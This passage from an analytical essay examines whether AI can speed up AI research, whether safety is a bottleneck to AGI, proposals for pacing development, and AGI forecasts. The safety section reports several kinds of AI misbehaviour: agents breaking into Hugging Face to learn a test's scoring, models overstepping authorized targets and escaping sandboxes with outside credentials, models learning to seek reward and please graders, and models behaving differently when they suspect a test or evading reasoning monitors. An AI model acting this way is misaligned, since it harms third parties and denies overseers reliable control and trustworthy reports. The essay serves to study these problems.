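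### Whether r is above one

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For example, the compute needed to run a good image-recognition system fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If cumulative research effort had doubled every 18 months, r would be 18/15 = 1.2. They use data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and conclude that r is probably above one. Davidson had earlier called the evidence from image recognition "pretty borderline" because the second doubling of efficiency had taken only slightly less than twice the effort of the first.

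There is good reason to suspect that such estimates are too high, because they include gains that came from having more chips, not from the researchers' work. Past researchers had more chips every year, which let them run more experiments and use methods that help only at scale. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, the number of chips is constant, so those gains would disappear.

In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute has an exponent of 0.45. If labour and compute grew at the same rate in the past, an r of 1.2 would fall to 1.2 × 0.55 = 0.66 once only labour grew, and the loop would fade.

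Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency let a laboratory run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, effective compute would grow along with labour, and r would return to 1.2. This applies to experiments that need a model of a certain ability, because training such a model would take less compute, but checking whether a method still helps at 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ operations however good the software is. Laboratories need both kinds of experiment, so in this example r would fall between 0.66 and 1.2, and the loop could either speed up or slow down.

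### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing compute. Many economists are more pessimistic. Davidson describes an extreme version of their view, in which no amount of thinking could speed up progress by more than a factor of two or three.

A simple model of this view is that every result takes some thinking and then some waiting for experiments. If thinking takes 55% of the time at first and experiments take 45%, then

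pace of progress = 1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

Both inputs start at 1. The table keeps compute at 1 and increases only labour.

| Research labour | Pace under Greenblatt's formula | Pace if every result must wait for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2.2 |

A thousandfold increase in labour transforms the field in one column but barely doubles its rate of progress in the other. The two formulas are hard to tell apart using past data because they give similar results for small changes. With 20% more labour, progress speeds up by 11% under Greenblatt's formula and 10% under the other. Davidson points out that few fields have suddenly received vastly more cognitive labour while their other inputs stayed the same.

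Better thinking can raise the ceiling of 2.2 somewhat by reducing the number of experiments researchers need. Davidson suggests that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear, and spend weeks analysing each result. Many improvements in prompting and harnesses also need no large experiments.

Training time is a separate obstacle, since nobody can use a new model until it has been trained. Davidson suggests that a laboratory could train for one month instead of three. This cuts training compute by a factor of three, which hardly matters if the software has just become 10,000 times more efficient. At today's pace, however, the laboratory would lose more time than it saved. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, making up a factor of three takes more than seven months, and the shorter run saves only two. Shorter training runs can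 therefore sustain an acceleration already under way but can't start one. Fine-tuning is more useful early on, because it often takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI can save experimental compute. The benchmark measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, using eight open-ended research tasks on subjects such as training language models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs it on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

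Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but published one they did not use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

For comparison, 24 human experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and limits, with at least two working on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

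If this result carried over to research at leading laboratories, it would weaken the pessimistic model considerably. Experiments that finished 2.3 times sooner would raise the ceiling on the pace of progress from 2.2 to about 5. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks may not be representative. Laboratories run many experiments at once on far more than one chip, and rarely have such a quick and reliable score.

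They also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient, at 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so efficiency may not have improved, but it also rose with the amount of thinking across the model's other settings. This suggests that labour, in this case the model's thinking, can replace some experimental compute, but it doesn't show how much.

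Other results support the feedback argument less. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Models have become much faster at reaching expert-level results, but their progress beyond that level has been slower. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a truly new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so these tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours of chip time.

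How much the lack of invention matters depends on where progress comes from. Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes, and models are already good at finding those. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the gains and attribute most of them to one invention, the transformer. If they are right, AI could speed up nearly all of a laboratory's daily work and still leave it waiting for the next idea of that size.

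Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of the loop. For progress to sustain itself in that model, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise effective research effort by about 17%. The productivity gains laboratories had reported implied only about 9%. Better choice of experiments could make up the difference under most of Cunningham's assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If human researchers received a third of the spending, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Automating most of the research may therefore have a much smaller effect than automating all of it.

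### What the laboratories report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, though the term usually suggests a system that rebuilds itself. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu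 did not claim the process runs by itself.

Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models in the analysis. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

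Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's wording also made the public picture less clear. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two.

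In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an account of AI in its own research. Jaffe and Sherburn cite it and a report from Anthropic for the claim that AI is automating a large amount of research at the leading laboratories. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported measures of how coding agents speed up its research and where their performance is still uneven. It groups the measures into inputs (such as how much researchers use agents), process (such as how active the researchers are) and outputs (such as code, experiments and capability scores).

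### Why the reports seem to conflict

OpenAI's distinction helps reconcile the reports. The share of code that AI writes describes how people work and can rise without progress speeding up. If coding takes four days of a ten-day project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 days. More code and experiments also do not guarantee better models. Google found no acceleration in the process as a whole, while Kavukcuoglu was describing AI's contribution to it.

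Both statements about Google DeepMind can be true. Suppose progress would have slowed by 30% because ideas were getting harder to find, and AI raised researchers' output by 43%. The two effects would cancel (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1), so progress would continue at its old rate even though AI had become a major factor. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after three more Gemini 4 models had come out, so the situation may have changed since the October report. Four releases in about five weeks are weak evidence of a change, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

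The difference between Anthropic and Google may also be real. Anthropic's result is the better evidence that AI can speed up research, because METR looked at outputs and considered other explanations. Owen's InnovationEval points to the limits of that speed-up. In the Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that the early answer is no. AI can double a laboratory's pace even if it cannot run the laboratory itself.

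Even a doubling of the pace of AI research does not show that r is above one, because a one-off improvement in tools would look the same at first. Such an improvement would raise the pace from 1 to 2 and leave it there, whereas a strong feedback loop would push it to 4 and beyond. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

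The next few years could therefore test the pessimistic model above. In that model, a laboratory with constant research compute would have to increase its labour elevenfold to double its pace, and more labour could then add at most another 11%. If Anthropic's speedup rises far above twofold without faster growth in compute, either the model is wrong or AI is getting much more out of each experiment.

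Pachocki's remark that an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable in 2027 relies on a comparison with mathematics, where AI has already produced one. The comparison is only partly convincing. A computer can check a finished proof with little compute, but testing a pretraining idea requires training a model. Small tests are feasible, since a lab with 10²⁶ operations of compute could use 1% of it for a thousand runs of 10²¹. But methods that help only at scale may fail these tests, and large runs take too much compute to try thousands of ideas. Pretraining does have one advantage over most research, because the loss gives a clear score. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss does not show that AI found the improvements behind it.

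### The bottlenecks that automated research would reach last

Automated research should work best on problems with a quick, reliable score, such as training efficiency or errors in reading images. It would work less well when results are slow to arrive. AI researchers could not shorten a six-month trial of whether an AI employee learns on the job, however fast they worked. With enough chips, they could test a thousand designs at once, but they would still get only two rounds of results a year. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about computing, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning but a larger cluster allows only more experiments per round.

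Physical experiments also take time. A robot has to wait for objects to fall, and new chips need factories that take years to build. Simulations can replace some physical tests, but only where they are accurate, and an AI system that lacks physical intuition may not notice their errors.

Goals that are hard to grade are another difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of their tasks, and its efficiency relative to human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had seen the scoring method, so the comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the drop is not statistically significant. Still, a real project can have much vaguer goals. A laboratory that wants its model to give better career advice has to decide what good advice is, and may wait years to find out whether the advice helped.

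Models also have trouble judging their own results. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This can waste a lot of work. If chance typically moves a score by 1%, the best of 20 useless changes will look almost 2% better than average. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark in which agents choose what to test, cites earlier findings that agents are overconfident about their success at coding tasks. The problem is probably worse when they have no outside score to check against.

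As AI speeds up the easily measured work, these slower problems will take up a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose AGI needs ten years of research at today's pace, eight on problems that AI can work on 20 times faster and two on problems it cannot speed up. If the problems must be solved one after another, the total falls to 2.4 years, including the two years for the slow problems. Making AI another ten times faster on the first group would save only about four months.

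Human approval could also determine the pace. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep people in charge of the process, according to Faisal. Davidson hopes laboratories will choose to move cautiously, which he calls a "very sensible bottleneck".

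## Whether safety is a bottleneck that scale does not remove

People who call safety a bottleneck for AGI may mean that an unsafe system cannot become general, because nobody could rely on it to do a job. Or they may mean that developers could build AGI without making it safe, but ought to wait until they know how to control it. In that case, safety is a bottleneck only if developers choose to wait or governments make them.

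### Whether an unsafe system can be general

An employer expects a bookkeeper to keep correct accounts and not to move money without asking. An AI that keeps perfect accounts but sometimes empties one to pay for more computing power would pass many tests and still be useless for the job. On this view, staying within instructions is part of being able to do the job, and developers have to achieve it to sell their products. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar pressure in hiring, where other companies become much more interested in a safety practice once a few recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

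Poor alignment can also limit what a model learns. A system is aligned if it tries to do what people want. In reinforcement learning, a model that focuses on satisfying its grader will learn the task if the grader judges answers well, but if the grader judges them poorly, as it might for career advice, the model learns to write answers that look good and its real ability stops improving. A laboratory that wanted to build a general system would have to solve this part of the alignment problem even if it did not care about safety.

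These arguments are right about part of safety. But a system can fail people by making a mistake or by skilfully doing something they did not want, and greater competence makes the second kind of failure worse. Weaker agents would have been safer in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

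Developers can also put checks around a model they do not fully trust. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of them on its own, but in only 4.3% with Auto-Review, a system that can refuse an agent's proposed actions. If such checks keep working, a company can sell a model without fixing its underlying behaviour, so customers' demand for reliability may not force it to solve alignment.

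None of the definitions of AGI in the first section requires obedience either, so it is more plausible that AGI could arrive without safety than that it requires safety.

### Newer models misbehave less

Safety would need no separate breakthrough if alignment improved along with everything else, and several measurements from 2026 suggest that it did. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI responded by designing a test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

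Anthropic measured something similar by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Greater ability alone will probably make models somewhat safer. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a follow-up message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, whereas Astra retains them. Better memory prevents the violations that occur when an agent with no bad aim forgets a prohibition.

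The table compares misbehaviour on OpenAI's computer tasks, measured without Auto-Review, with scores on Artificial Analysis's broad index of ability. OpenAI published both sets of figures.

| Model | Misbehaviour | Index of ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 60.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | 65.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 61.2 |

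Among the three Claude models, misbehaviour fell as ability rose. But Astra misbehaved about a ninth as often as Sol, although the two scored almost the same on the index, and less often than Fable 5.1, which scored higher. The index probably understates Astra's progress, since Astra was far better than Sol at unfamiliar games. Even so, general ability seems unlikely to explain most of the ninefold drop.

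The Claude figures from the sandbox test support the same conclusion. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Mythos 5 was capable enough to upload a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. This ability did not keep it inside the sandbox. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out before Mythos 5.2, already had a rate of 3.3%, so later gains in ability hardly changed the result.

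Targeted training is therefore more likely to be the main cause. OpenAI lists alignment, pretraining and reinforcement learning among the efforts behind Astra, but does not say how much each contributed. A laboratory could test the effect of size by giving a small model and a large one the same alignment training. If both misbehaved equally rarely, size would not be the reason.

If targeted training is the cause, this part of safety looks like an engineering task. Developers saw a failure, built a test for it and trained the next model to avoid it, all within a few months. They still had to do this work, so scale alone did not remove the problem.

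A score of 0% also does not mean that the model never oversteps. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of trials. With 300 trials, a model that overstepped 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of scoring 0% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If such a model did a million comparable tasks for customers, it would overstep about 10,000 times.

### Pleasing the grader

The answers a grader scores highly are usually, but not always, the ones users want, so a model may learn to seek high scores instead of trying to help users. This is hard to detect, because a model that seeks high scores and one that tries to help users will behave identically as long as the answers users want also score highest.

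For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more.

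This is direct evidence against the idea that more scale brings alignment, because the run increased reinforcement learning, one of the inputs that the broad reading of "scaling alone" relies on. However, the run included no safety training, so it shows the direction in which reinforcement learning changed one model, but not how a finished product behaves. o3 is also much older than the models in the table above.

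*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that making the training more varied without using more compute will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts during training, spread evenly over its tasks. A technique that works on only one task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 tasks, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward on all 10,000 attempts in either case.

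The prediction matters for AGI because developers use varied training to make models general. If varied training also favours reward-seeking, it makes models harder to trust as well as more general.

But careful reading and honest effort also work everywhere, as reward-seeking does, so variety alone does not determine which habit a model learns. The graders' errors matter more. If every grader were perfect, honest work would earn as much as reward-seeking. But if 2% of tasks gave full marks for a shortcut, a model that looked for shortcuts would earn slightly more, and training would reinforce the difference thousands of times. Better graders should therefore help, though they will be harder to build as the work becomes harder to check. The prediction also assumes fixed compute. If a laboratory added compute but no new tasks, the model would get more practice at the narrow techniques too.

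### When the model suspects a test

The favourable figures all come from tests, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being watched. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

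This could make a low rate of misbehaviour almost meaningless. If the same 96% applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, the model would suspect nothing in 40 out of 1,000 scenarios. It would break out in 31 of the 1,000, an average of 3.1%. That average would be the same whether the model misbehaved 78% of the time when it thought nobody was checking (if all 31 were among those 40) or 0% of the time (if none were).

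The 78% figure is an extreme, and the two figures come from different tests. A model may also consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But running more tests of the same kind can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a more capable model will probably be better at recognising them.

Developers also monitor models' written reasoning, which works only if the text reflects how a model reached its decision. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when testers explicitly asked the model to evade the monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks, and it needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. It still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

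The second of those reasons results directly from progress. When a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has no reasoning to read. Pachocki expects both trends to continue, with today's main auditing methods getting weaker and models becoming more aware of tests and training. OpenAI earlier hoped that safety and capability would improve together. That may be true for following instructions, but monitoring now seems to get harder as capability increases.

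Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could let developers check a model without relying on what it writes or how it behaves in tests. A complete account of the model's mechanisms would come closest to making this possible. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from that aim to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a primary defence.

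Safety fits the definition of a research bottleneck fairly well. Developers know how to train away a failure they have seen, but they have no dependable way to find out how a model would behave in a situation it classifies as unmonitored with high confidence. More compute has so far made this harder to find out. The problem is a bottleneck only for safe AGI, since a company can build and sell a system without solving it.

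### Common limits

Even if safety does not hold back AGI by itself, developers can agree to make progress depend on it. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit.

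Loss has some advantages for this purpose, since developers already track it and it measures progress no matter how much of the research AI has done. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman supported the idea and that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for setting limits.

Different companies' models are hard to compare in practice. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, so a naive comparison of loss per token would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Three people responding on OpenAI's side said the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference would be easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

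Kaplan wants to cooperate on pacing measures but sees serious drawbacks in a limit on loss. The main one, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss can still exceed it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

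Kaplan also worries that companies might respond by training smaller base models and relying on heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Højmark's experiment gives this worry some support, because reinforcement learning moved o3 towards its grader. A rule meant to gain time for alignment could therefore lead developers to use training that makes alignment harder.

A limit would still slow progress. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that it could at most halve the pace, if the result applies to the leading laboratories. Larsen and colleagues conclude that such a limit would be good but worse than other ways of pacing progress. Companies would need competent auditors to catch attempts to raise a model's measured loss without reducing its ability. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use fully. If efficiency improves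 sixfold a year, a company that waited six months could apply a gain of almost two and a half times (√6) as soon as the limit ended. A rival that stole the methods could use them even earlier. Larsen and colleagues reply that the time gained may be worth this later jump, and that some limits might never end or loosen only gradually.

Limiting the research itself could avoid such a build-up. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities and let them use the rest for safety. When the purpose of some work is unclear, Westover and Sheffield would prefer to count it as capabilities research, because companies will be tempted to relabel capabilities work as safety work.

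According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead have companies track a capability score for the finished model, test directly whether it can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related measurements, including how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

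Testing whether a model can evade its monitor addresses the real concern more directly than measuring loss does. But a model that recognises the test might deliberately fail to evade the monitor, and Kaplan's scheme depends on this not happening. In a reply to Davidmanheim, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman raises the broader problem that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, even if it is. He thinks researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If so, a limit whose milestone required such evidence would become an indefinite pause, and companies would be tempted to accept a weaker milestone.

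### A waiting period

Amodei avoids this difficulty by setting a waiting period instead of a milestone. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, his outline for legislation includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic has already introduced a 14-day wait for its own models, according to Gangwar.

To see how such a wait would work, suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the current pace, and the newest model would make research either two or ten times as fast once the company could use it.

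| Waiting period | Time to the next model, twofold speed-up | Time to the next model, tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer in the milder case and four times as long in the extreme one. It slows progress little while AI is only a useful assistant, and most when people have the least time to react. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle much less in both cases.

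A fixed period can end before anyone has learned enough. It suits an engineering task, such as testing a new model for known faults and repairing them. But if safety depends on finding a new way to tell what models do when they are unobserved, 90 days may pass without any progress on it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. As with Pachocki's similar measure, it is hard to decide how much improvement is enough.

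Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects that include alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Nothing technical seems to have prevented Anthropic from starting in November, so safety was a bottleneck here because the company chose to delay for it.

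### Objections to waiting

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", accusing a leading company of shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its rivals (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf supports regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but also asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Its share sale in November raised $81 billion.

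How much this objection matters depends on the rule. Rich companies can afford compulsory risk assessments and outside tests more easily than small ones, so these rules could protect the leaders. A limit on capability restricts whoever reaches it first and lets the others catch up, but the choice of measure can still favour some companies. A limit on loss, for example, would hurt a company that relies on strong pretraining more than one that relies on reinforcement learning, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of which measure to use. Karpf's question is a good reason for governments or independent bodies to set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

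Others object to the delay itself. Amodei predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, many people would die during each year of waiting from diseases that could have been cured. Someone who thinks that market pressure already makes models safer could add that the large drops in misbehaviour came within months, without any pause.

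This argument would be strong if the tests showed how models behave outside them. But the improvement is greatest in behavior developers can observe, and a delay is meant to help with behavior they cannot. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the safety claim more than he argues for it.

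A wait also achieves little if only one company waits. Anthropic's six-week wait will delay AGI only if Anthropic would otherwise have built it first, and by no more than its lead over the next company. If the company that overtakes it is less careful, the delay could make AGI less safe. Amodei therefore wants legislation and cooperation with China as well as voluntary steps. For a company acting alone, moving staff to safety research may be the more useful part of the decision, because other companies can use the findings even if they don't wait.

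## What each view predicts and how its forecasts have fared

How people predict when AGI will arrive depends on what they think today's models lack. Those who think scaling is enough extend a trend until it crosses a threshold. Those who expect research bottlenecks estimate how long each will take to remove and add up the times. Those who think the current method is wrong have to guess when somebody will find a better one.

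### Turning a view into a date

METR's time horizon, which measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, is a convenient trend to extrapolate. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks that take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Sarma and colleagues report that a similar measure, for 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and may have grown faster since.

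A forecaster might expect AGI once a model can do a month's or a year's work with 80% success. The table shows when models would reach each threshold if the length of the tasks they can do doubled every seven months or every four.

| Threshold | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month's work (160 hours) | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | June 2029 |

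The second threshold is 12.5 times as high as the first, but with exponential growth, models would reach it only 14 to 25 months later. All four dates fall within three and a half years of each other. This narrow range depends on the assumptions that the trend will continue and that a model able to do a year of software work would be an AGI. If either is false, the real date could be far outside the range.

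Trend forecasts can also shift a lot when their inputs change. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain and when developers could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Later analysts put newer trends into the same kind of model and got about 2030.

Bottleneck forecasts have wider ranges even when the forecaster knows what the bottlenecks are. In the earlier example of four problems solved one after another, each taking 1.5 years on average, the total time has an 80% chance of falling between 2.6 and 10 years. If the number of problems could be anywhere from two to eight, the range runs from under a year to almost 18 years.

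If AGI needs a completely different method, forecasters can't extend a trend or add up the time needed to solve a list of known problems. A forecaster who expects the discovery to take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success every year, should give an 80% range of about 2 to 46 years. LeCun gave a similarly wide forecast in October 2024, when he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" but could take much longer.

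A forecaster who finds all three views plausible can give each one a weight. The weights below and the 90% in the first row are invented. The other two probabilities follow from the examples above.

| View | Chance of AGI within 5 years if the view is right | Weight today | Weight after 5 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| Four bottlenecks in series | 43% | 50% | 61% |
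| Wrong method | 22% | 20% | 33% |

The combined chance of AGI within five years is 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 43% + 0.2 × 22%, or about 53%. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it would be 69%. The last column shows how the forecaster should revise the weights if AGI does not arrive within that time. Under the scaling view, that outcome had only a 10% chance, so this view loses most of its weight, while the view that the method is wrong gains weight.

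### What surveys of researchers found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025) and received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics and about a fifth from students. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey question covers every current approach, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a verdict on language models. By March 2025, when the study came out, those approaches included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The question is therefore closest to the broad reading of "scaling alone", with methods fixed as of early 2025, though some respondents may have imagined only a bigger GPT-4. It does not test the loose reading, which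 allows new architectures, because those would not be current approaches.

The result is also weak evidence of when respondents expect AGI. A researcher who expected a breakthrough in 2026 and AGI in 2028 should have answered "unlikely", just like one who expected AGI in 2090. The 76% may not refer to all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

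In a newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2047 on the same assumption. If the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century is included, the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

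Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues call scaling the central disagreement and attach rough dates to each camp. People who think current architectures are enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who call for targeted improvements to the architecture expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who call for a new paradigm expect it in the 2050s or later. Individuals do not always fit these ranges. LeCun, for example, rejects language models as a route to AGI, but his forecast of a "decade" would end in 2034. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific years among the least reliable signals, well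 below trends in compute.

### Current forecasts

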